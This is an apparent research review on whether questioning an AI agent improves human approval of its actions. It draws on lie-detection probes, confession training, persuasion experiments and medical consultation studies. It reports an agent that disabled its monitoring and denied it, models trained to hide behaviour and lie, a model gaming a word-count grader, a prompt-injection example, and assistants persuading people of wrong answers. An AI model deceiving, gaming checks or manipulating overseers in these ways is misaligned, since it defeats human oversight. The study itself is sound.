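The same thing happens when models work as agents. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, and a false objection changed 15 to 34 per cent. An apology doesn't show that the agent has changed its mind. One of Lee's models opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its right answers.

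### Detecting lies with follow-up questions

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had disconnected a program from a monitoring system and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

It is hard to prove that a false answer is a lie, because that requires evidence that the model believed something else. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of those that assumed the user was a woman used feminine word forms when it translated the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Its reasoning showed that it "knew" the user's gender and had decided to deny knowing it.

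A direct question fails against such a model if the overseer relies on the reply. Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies from what happens inside the model as it answers. In one method, they ask "did you lie in the last message?" and use a probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in the model's internal activity, to examine that activity as the model answers. They ignore whether the answer is yes or no. In another method, they ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and measure how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

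Cooney and colleagues compared these with a probe that needs no follow-up question and with a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Method | Accuracy when instructions told the model to lie | Accuracy when training taught it to lie | Trained lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
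|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" with a probe | 81% | 65% | about 31% |
| 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | about 1% |
| Probe without a follow-up | 85% | 52% | about 5% |
| AI model reading the reasoning | – | 82% | – |

The last column is a rough calculation. It is based on the assumption that the three internal methods raised an alarm on 1 per cent of honest answers in the test, the rate Cooney and colleagues had set for ordinary answers. The 82 per cent for the AI model that reads the reasoning is probably too favourable, because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed what the tested model believed.

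Small errors in setting a detector's threshold can make it look much better than it is. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the study's code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

False alarms matter because most answers are presumably honest. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies, the "Did you lie?" probe would catch about three of them and raise about ten false alarms. An alarm would be a good reason to check the log but not to refuse the request outright. An overseer in a chat window usually can't use these probes, because they require access to the model's internals.

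Other results for follow-up questions are mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added a scripted exchange in which the user asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and the model answers yes. This made little overall difference to a probe tested on the same kind of task it was trained on. On other tasks, it sometimes helped with Llama models but made detection worse with Qwen models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses more varied training data, with 13 kinds of follow-up question. Some ask about sources or confidence, and others ask for specifics about what the model has just said.

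### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also try to make the answers more honest. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI is testing. After the model finishes a task, the software prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have done, whether the model's answer did each of these things, and any uncertainties. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward the model earned for the task.

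This should favour honesty even if the AI judge that grades the confessions makes mistakes. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

OpenAI tested the idea by asking a model to write sentences with a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the model's answers, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100 per cent, even though the same weak judge graded them.

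In later tests with other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to admit that it had broken a rule. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since even the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. Results varied between tests, and the trained model seemed to do worse than the untrained one on a test that involved deliberately poor performance. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring too high.

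*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives, which the training examples did not cover.

Confessions would fit into an approval request fairly easily. A confession covers steps the agent has already taken, and by the time the agent asks to send report.csv, it has read the invoices and written the file. The software could ask for a confession about those steps and show it to the overseer. However, OpenAI found that models fail to confess more often when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose. An agent that mistook the vendor's note for a real instruction might honestly report that it had followed all its instructions.

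Requiring approval could also weaken the incentive to confess. The method works because confessing doesn't reduce the reward for the task, whereas confessing to an overseer may lead them to refuse the request. If a developer trained an agent on how often people approved its requests, the agent could learn that confessing lowers its reward.

### Three questions about report.csv

Some answers point to something the overseer can look up, while the overseer has to take others on trust.

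| Question | How the answer could fail | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| "What is in the first three rows of report.csv, and which file did each row come from?" | The agent answers from memory or makes up the rows | The whole answer, against the file and the action log |
| "Why does the file contain individual invoices?" | The agent gives a plausible reason and leaves out the vendor's note | Any document the agent mentions, but not whether it was the real reason |
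| "Have you followed all the user's instructions?" | The agent is mistaken, wants to please or lies | Nothing in a plain yes |

The question about the rows works even if the agent is dishonest, as long as the overseer checks the file. The question about the reason is worth asking because the agent may mention the vendor's note, which the overseer can then read and discover the attack. If the agent doesn't mention the note, the overseer still can't rule out that something in the agent's sources misled it.

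The overseer can replace the last question with a request whose answer can be checked: "List each restriction the user gave, and show me the part of the file that meets it." The agent would then have to put "summary totals only" next to rows of individual invoices. It could leave that restriction off the list, so the overseer should compare the list with the user's original message.

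## Does talking with the agent make people trust bad proposals?

Questioning an agent about report.csv may make an overseer more willing to approve sending it, even if the file breaks the user's instruction. A fixed approval request gives the overseer one piece of text to judge, but an agent that answers questions can respond to each doubt, choose which facts to mention and keep adding reasons until the overseer runs out of objections or time. Merely questioning a speaker also tends to make people find that speaker more honest.

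Overseers are sometimes right to be persuaded. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. An agent that points the overseer to the right log entry persuades rationally. But the two can be hard to tell apart when a speaker picks out the true facts that favour one side, as an agent defending its own proposal might.

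### Conversations compared with written messages

The largest experiments on this question concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final agreement with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same kind of model.

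A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than a written message from it did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points (52 per cent). That works out to roughly 7 points of movement for the messages and 10 for the conversations.

Being able to reply accounts for only part of the gap. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people in them probably read much more than 200 words. A longer message might have narrowed the gap.

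The settings that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive instruction told the model to use facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

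Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive models, training and instructions. The AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation in those conditions, and 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conditions. A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear roughly six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with an average of about one.

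The false claims were probably a by-product of this persuasiveness rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. An agent might therefore win approval for a bad proposal without saying anything false, by giving the overseer many true facts that have little to do with the risk.

### More claims than a person can check

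Much of the AI's persuasive power seems to come from the amount it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses for persuading people, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

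The researchers then limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed. Its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, the same as for debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners who heard more false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as those who heard more true ones.

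Overseers would rarely have time to check every claim. At 30 seconds each, 37 claims would take more than 18 minutes to check, while a typical conversation in the first of these experiments lasted 14 minutes. Limiting the length of an agent's answers might therefore help. But the researchers shortened and slowed the AI's replies at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show whether a length limit alone would be enough.

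There is less evidence that AI persuades people by tailoring its arguments to them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information about participants, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. This increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. An overseer's question might be more useful to a persuader than this information, because it reveals a specific doubt just before the agent replies. However, none of these experiments separately measured the effect of answering objections.

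### Is it the chat or the sales pitch?

In a shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) separated the effect of a chat window from that of an AI trying to persuade. They asked 2,012 people to choose an eBook from a real catalogue. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would lead people to a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

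| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

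The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, while the chat window alone had little, since the neutral chatbot's result was not reliably different from the search engine's. By analogy, an agent that only quotes the log should be less of a concern than one that argues for sending the file.

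The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of people still chose a book they knew the chatbot was promoting. A warning on an approval screen that the agent may be biased towards its own proposal might therefore have little effect.

This result doesn't show that people chose badly. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books should have been no worse on average than the others. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. An unsafe proposal is different because accepting it does damage.

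### Talking people out of correct answers

Conversation can also lead people to give up correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions that had a right answer. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then advised them on five of their answers. Some students could discuss each question with it for up to five minutes, while the others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without a reason.

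The researchers told the GPT-4.5 assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the last question, it always defended the wrong answer, to students who had all given the right one with an average confidence of 95 per cent. After a conversation, 42 per cent of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent after a hint.

The results depended on how well the assistant had done on the first four questions and whether students had received feedback (the correct answer after each one).

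| First four questions | Switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Assistant always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Assistant always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Assistant always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Everyday work with a good agent most resembles the first row, because the agent is usually right and the user can often see that its work turned out well. In that group, two thirds of the students who talked with the assistant gave up an answer they had been almost certain of. When students got no feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and they followed it even after it had been wrong four times in a row.

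The hint is a weak comparison because it contained no argument, so the difference between 42 and 17 per cent combines the effect of hearing reasons with the effect of being able to respond to them. A fixed approval request that included a written argument might produce a rate between the two. The students also earned nothing for correct answers and could not look anything up, whereas an overseer can often open the file and check.

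Longer conversations did little to protect people from being persuaded. In the second experiment, people who exchanged more messages were slightly less likely to follow the assistant, but in the third and fourth, conversation length was unrelated to persuasion.

A conversation can expose a false claim if the assistant gives it up. Across the four experiments, the AI assistants abandoned their position in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. An admission was therefore strong evidence of a wrong answer, unlike a retraction from a model that backs down whenever a user pushes back. But these assistants had been told to defend wrong answers that they could often have corrected, so their admissions were more informative than a confused agent's would be.

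This safeguard may be weakening as models improve. In the fourth experiment, the newer GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 per cent of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer.

Even people who realized the assistant was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, participants whose assistant had been wrong four times rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely. An overseer in the same position might correct one error and carry on when it would be better to stop the agent.

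### Why approving an action differs from changing an opinion

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could get people to act, which is different from persuading them to agree. The models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies of 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

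The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second study, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the best strategy, which combined several techniques. A ten-point shift in political opinion is therefore a poor guide to how many extra unsafe actions an overseer would approve.

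The two effects also occurred in different groups, with opinions changing mostly among people who had not supported the cause and signatures coming mostly from those who already did. Overseers may resemble the second group, since they approve most requests and may need little persuasion. But people can sign a petition they agree with without checking any facts, whereas whether to approve the request involving report.csv depends on what the file contains.

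An overseer can check that fact by opening the file but cannot look up whether immigration should rise or fall, and a person who changes their mind about immigration has not necessarily made an error.

Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so a change in an overseer's confidence matters only if it crosses their threshold for approving. Suppose an overseer approves a file only when they are at least 80 per cent sure it is safe. A ten-point rise in confidence changes the decision if they started at 75 per cent, but not if they started at 40 or 95. Talking with the agent could therefore have a large effect on doubtful cases, where overseers are most likely to ask questions, even if it has no effect on clear ones.

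An AI's effect on people's opinions can fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their 2026 experiments, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who is persuaded only briefly can still approve an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

### Conversations that explain a recommendation

Most of the persuasion experiments used an AI instructed to persuade people. Most agents have no such instruction, so research on explanations is closer to ordinary use in this respect. It tests whether people make better decisions when an AI system can explain its advice in conversation.

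He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Participants saw eleven details about each applicant, such as income and loan size, and decided on their own. They then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer.

Some participants could explore explanations of the prediction on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds of explanation through a conversation, where they could ask, for example, which details had mattered most or what was the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. In one version, a large language model answered questions that users typed in their own words.

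Conversation improved people's understanding of the AI and raised their trust in it, but only to a limited extent. People relied on the AI too much whether they used the dashboard or the conversation, and the version with a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. A fluent answer from a language model may strengthen that illusion because it sounds more plausible.

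The dashboard also led to overreliance, so replacing conversation with a well-organized display would not necessarily solve the problem. Having people decide for themselves first did not prevent overreliance either, so the obvious safeguard of asking overseers to record a judgment before they question the agent may not be enough.

People can do better than an AI when they have reason to expect mistakes and a way to recognize them. In a pilot study reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a deliberately poor model. The researchers had trained it on little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect, showed them the true figures during a practice phase and paid them for accuracy in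 the main task.

The participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. During practice, one group had a chat assistant that could explain the model, and the other had written questions and answers. The two groups' performance did not differ, and both made only modest use of the help.

The pilot had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured what people had learned after the researchers took the help away, whereas an overseer would have the agent's answers while deciding. Still, the participants beat the model without using the help much. Practice with feedback and their own knowledge of when people ride bikes probably helped them more than conversation did.

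Kruschel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people who could ask questions about a model found answers faster and understood the model better than people with a static display. Better understanding is a benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that people reject more of the model's bad advice.

### When higher trust does harm

If a conversation makes overseers approve more safe proposals and no more unsafe ones, their higher trust is an improvement. If approvals of both rise equally, the conversation has made overseers more lenient. Whether this leniency does harm overall depends on how common unsafe proposals are and how much damage they do.

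Let *p* be the share of proposals that are unsafe. Let *Δr* be the rise in the share of safe proposals that overseers approve after a conversation, and *Δw* the same rise for unsafe ones. If an unsafe approval does *k* times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the conversation helps overall when:

(1 − *p*) × *Δr* > *k* × *p* × *Δw*

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues is an encouraging example. On the first four questions, the assistant sometimes disagreed with the student and was sometimes right. Among students who received no feedback, 81 per cent accepted a right answer after a conversation and 25 per cent after a hint. For wrong answers, the figures were 48 and 32 per cent. Compared with a hint, conversation therefore raised acceptance by 56 percentage points when the assistant was right and by 16 when it was wrong.

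If 5 per cent of proposals were unsafe and overseers reacted the same way, talking with the agent would help unless approving an unsafe proposal did more than about 67 times as much damage as refusing a safe one. Deleting a company's only copy of its customer records could easily exceed that ratio, but putting a file in the wrong folder would not.

This example is probably too favourable to conversation. The comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory, and on the first question the difference was too small to detect (after a conversation, 65 per cent of students accepted a right answer and 59 per cent a wrong one). The students also initially disagreed with the assistant, so their acceptance of right answers could rise a lot. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers already approved 91.7 per cent of legitimate requests from a short description alone, so that rate could rise by at most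 8.3 points. With that rise for legitimate requests and the same 16-point rise for unsafe ones, the break-even ratio falls from 67 to about 10.

A more persuasive speaker can increase people's acceptance of bad advice more than their acceptance of good advice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6 per cent of the time when it steered them towards the right answer and 45.7 per cent when it steered them towards the wrong one. The figures for human partners, who earned money for persuading them, were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent.

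Replacing the human partner with the AI thus raised acceptance of right answers by 3.5 points and of wrong answers by 10.3. More persuasive consultants had a similar effect on judges in the debate experiments. If 5 per cent of proposals were unsafe, a change like this would do more harm than good if an unsafe approval were more than about six times as damaging as a wrongful refusal. However, Claude became less persuasive over the quiz's ten questions, while the human partners did not, so people seem to have learned some caution.

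What people already know affects how well they can separate good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues combined data from their four experiments and found that people who were 50 per cent confident in their initial answer were almost as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. Among people who were 90 per cent confident, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the right answer. Most of this difference came from people who were confidently right and resisted the argument for a wrong answer.

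An overseer who is unsure what the auditor should receive therefore has little protection against a claim that the auditor needs every invoice. General expertise may not protect the overseer either, since people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion in those subjects. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat better.

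Conversation can also correct false beliefs, even strongly held ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that AI models could substantially lower or raise belief in conspiracy theories, depending on which they were told to do. Compared with people the AI had tried to correct, people it had misled rated it as more informative and collaborative and reported more trust in AI. An overseer's sense that an exchange went well is therefore poor evidence that the agent's answers were true.

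More encouragingly, in the same study, later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, and telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Developers could easily add such an instruction to an agent. It would help least when the agent is itself mistaken, for example about whether the vendor's note was a real instruction.

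## What do medical consultations and approval calls show?

Doctors often have to make decisions about patients they have not examined, using what a colleague tells them. The colleague is usually honest and, unlike the AI in most persuasion experiments, has not been told to persuade anyone. These consultations therefore show how well questioning works under fairly good conditions, and how it compares with examining the patient directly.

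### Antibiotic approval calls

Many hospitals restrict certain antibiotics because overuse encourages resistant bacteria. Under a prior-approval system, a doctor who wants to prescribe one must phone the hospital's antimicrobial stewardship programme and justify the choice to a pharmacist or an infectious disease specialist. The doctor knows the patient and wants approval. The reviewer can ask questions but learns about the case largely from the doctor, much as an overseer learns about a proposed action from an agent.

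Callers often give inaccurate information. Linkin, Paris and colleagues (2006), in *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, compared what callers said with the patients' medical records. In 39 per cent of calls, the caller got at least one clinically important fact wrong, such as the patient's current antibiotics. The odds of an error were about twice as high when the caller came from a surgical team, and also when a fellow (a doctor still training in infectious diseases) took the call instead of a pharmacist. Who asks the questions may therefore affect how accurate the answers are, although fellows and pharmacists may have received different kinds of call.

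A second study, *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007), examined whether these errors affected the advice. A panel of experts read case summaries based on the medical records and judged the specialists' advice. The panel agreed on 163 of 200 calls, and the researchers analysed only those, which probably left out many of the hardest cases. The odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given wrong facts.

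If specialists gave inappropriate advice in a hypothetical 20 per cent of accurate calls, an odds ratio of 2.2 would raise the share to about 35 per cent. Errors about laboratory results, such as which bacteria had grown in a patient's samples, had a much stronger association, with an odds ratio of 7.5, which would raise the same 20 per cent to about 65 per cent. No other type of error had a clear effect on its own.

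Many of these mistakes resembled unsafe approvals, because the panel's most common objection was that the patient did not need the treatment. The errors that mattered most concerned facts the hospital had on file. Linkin and colleagues recommend that both sides confirm critical data before relying on it. Both studies show that many errors remain after an ordinary conversation between professionals. Neither compared calls with more and fewer questions, so they do not show how many errors the specialists' questions removed.

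An approval rule can also distort the records that a specialist would use to check a caller's account. At one university hospital, the recorded rate of hospital-acquired infections rose by 30 per cent in the month an antibiotic management programme began. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) reports that there was no real outbreak. Doctors had begun to document infections more readily to justify the antibiotics they were already prescribing.

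The doctors may not have been lying. Calfee described some of the diagnoses as "gray zone" calls, according to *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo outbreak*. The nurses who tracked infections had also begun to rely more on the treating doctor's diagnosis and less on specific clinical criteria, which left more room for judgment. An agent rewarded for winning approval could similarly learn to label a borderline file "summary", but it would have less influence over the action log.

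### Asking a colleague or examining the patient

In a curbside consultation, a doctor informally asks a colleague for advice about a patient the colleague does not see. In a formal consultation, the colleague examines the patient and reads the medical record. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (Burden et al., 2013) compared the two for the same patients at Denver Health, a public hospital in Colorado.

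The consultants were 18 hospitalists, doctors who specialize in treating hospital patients. When a colleague asked for informal advice, the hospitalist could ask questions as usual but could not look at the patient's record. After giving advice, the hospitalist arranged for a second hospitalist to do a formal consultation within a few hours. The second hospitalist knew only who the patient was and what the colleague had asked. The two then compared what they had learned and advised.

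The information in the curbside consultation was faulty for 24 of the 47 patients (51 per cent). The colleague gave wrong information in 13 cases, left something out in 16, and did both in five of these.

| Result of the formal consultation | Curbside information accurate and complete (23 patients) | Curbside information faulty (24 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differed | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
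| Patient's care changed | 6 (26%) | 22 (92%) |
| The change was major | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Doctors judged the curbside consultation insufficient | 2 (9%) | 16 (67%) |

Two doctors can disagree even when they have the same facts, and the formal consultation sometimes dealt with problems the colleague had not asked about. Care changed for 26 per cent of the patients whose information was accurate, which gives a rough idea of how often it changes for these reasons. At that rate, it would have changed for about six of the patients with faulty information, but it changed for 22. The faulty information may explain the other 16 changes, although complicated patients are probably both harder to describe and harder to treat.

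In one case, the colleague asked when to order a follow-up chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The formal consultation led to a change of antibiotics, because the patient had sepsis and an infection resistant to several drugs. A good answer to the colleague's question would not have addressed the main problem. A doctor quoted by MDedge warns that giving curbside advice means "giving up your opportunity to make an alternative diagnosis".

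The hospitalists asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 curbside consultations and more than five in 13. But Burden and colleagues found no association between the number of questions and whether the information the hospitalists were given was accurate and complete. The department and seniority of the colleague seeking advice did not predict this either.

The questions may still have helped. A confusing account probably prompts more questions, which could hide their benefit, and 47 patients are too few to reveal a modest effect. The hospitalists might also have received worse information if they had asked nothing. But half of the accounts were still faulty after experienced doctors had questioned a colleague, and the doctors discovered this by seeing the patient and checking the record.

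The study has some weaknesses. The two hospitalists judged their own consultations, although an independent senior doctor agreed in 24 of the 28 cases where they thought care had changed. Denver Health may also treat more complicated patients than other hospitals, so the error rate could be lower elsewhere.

### Restating the case at a handover

Doctors also rely on each other's accounts at the end of a shift, when the outgoing doctor hands patients over to the incoming one. I-PASS, a programme for improving these conversations, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions, so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

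Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied the I-PASS handover method in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months before I-PASS and six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took an average of 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before I-PASS.

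These results do not show how much the questions contributed. The hospitals introduced the restating step together with a fixed order for the information, new written documents, a two-hour workshop, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Doctors then improved on all 14 elements of written and spoken handovers that the researchers measured. The questions may have prevented many errors, or the better summaries may have left little to ask about. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign hospitals to use the programme with or without the restating step.

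The programme as a whole probably reduced errors, but the study had no control group of hospitals. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, so a general change in patients' health is a less likely explanation for the fall in errors. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved there.

Later results are also mixed. A study of 32 hospitals found a 47 per cent fall in harmful events, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handovers were still better on eight of nine measures after 18 months, but readmissions did not fall significantly.

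An overseer could restate an agent's proposal in the same way, for example by writing "So you will send the auditor a file that contains only totals." If the file also contains individual invoices, a careful agent would object. But the restatement works like a leading question, so the agent might agree anyway.

Doctors do not always ask questions when they can. Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025), in *Medical handovers*, filmed 12 simulated intensive-care handovers by junior doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital. The incoming doctors gave 206 responses of only a word or two, such as "yes" or "okay". They asked no questions while their colleague described the patient's identity, reason for admission, medical history and course before admission, even during pauses. When they spoke up during the description of the patient's current condition, they mostly asked for clarification or confirmation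 rather than challenging what they had heard.

Incoming doctors asked most of their questions at the end of the handover. In half the handovers, the outgoing doctor invited questions, and in the other half the incoming doctor asked without an invitation. One incoming doctor, when invited, asked about allergies. Harms and colleagues think that doctors learn unspoken rules about when a question is appropriate. By analogy, an approval screen that invites questions at a clear point, between the description and the buttons, might get more of them than a chat box that is always open. The researchers did not measure whether the questions prevented errors.

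### Alerts that doctors can only accept or override

Medication alerts work more like a fixed approval request. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Most systems do not let the doctor ask why the warning matters for this patient, or tell it that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

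Doctors override a large share of these alerts, and repeated irrelevant warnings can wear down their attention, as in approval fatigue. But the doctor often already knows about the risk and has accepted it or planned extra tests, so an override is not necessarily a mistake.

Alerts also differ from an agent's approval requests in that the doctor proposes the action and the software warns against it. The doctor usually has more information about the patient than the software does, so being unable to question the software may do little harm. An overseer often has less information than the agent about how it carried out the task, and so has more to gain from an explanation.

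### Doctors who review proposals from medical AI

The closest medical parallel to an AI agent's request is a treatment plan that an AI system proposes and a doctor must approve. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. In this version, AMIE was not supposed to give patients individual medical advice. After each interview, it wrote a structured note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

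In each of 60 scenarios, actors playing patients consulted AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. Experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them. They could read the full transcript, edit the text, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The screen had no feature for questioning AMIE.

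The reviewing doctors sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3 per cent). They sent the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages at the same rate, but only 80 per cent of the early-career doctors' messages. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct more often than either human group's, which may partly justify its high approval rate.

However, the doctors' edits did not improve AMIE's diagnoses overall. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved the diagnosis in 12. Vedadi and colleagues caution that editors and raters may have had different purposes in mind, since doctors write notes for patients, colleagues and billing departments. The result still suggests that an experienced overseer can make a good proposal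 worse.

Questioning might have helped with that problem, because a doctor who doubted one of AMIE's diagnoses could have asked which symptoms supported it before editing it. But AMIE could also have talked the doctor out of a correct edit, and the experiment doesn't show which would have happened more often.

The raters approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the AMIE cases. They thought the doctor had too little information in just 6.7 per cent of the cases, and more often thought the doctor had not edited the note appropriately. Extra facts from AMIE would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem.

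The doctors could catch AMIE's mistakes by reading the transcript, without asking it anything. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read the transcript could see that the patient had mentioned the pain. If the doctor had asked AMIE instead, it might have repeated its error. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewing doctors could consistently correct details that AMIE had made up or misremembered.

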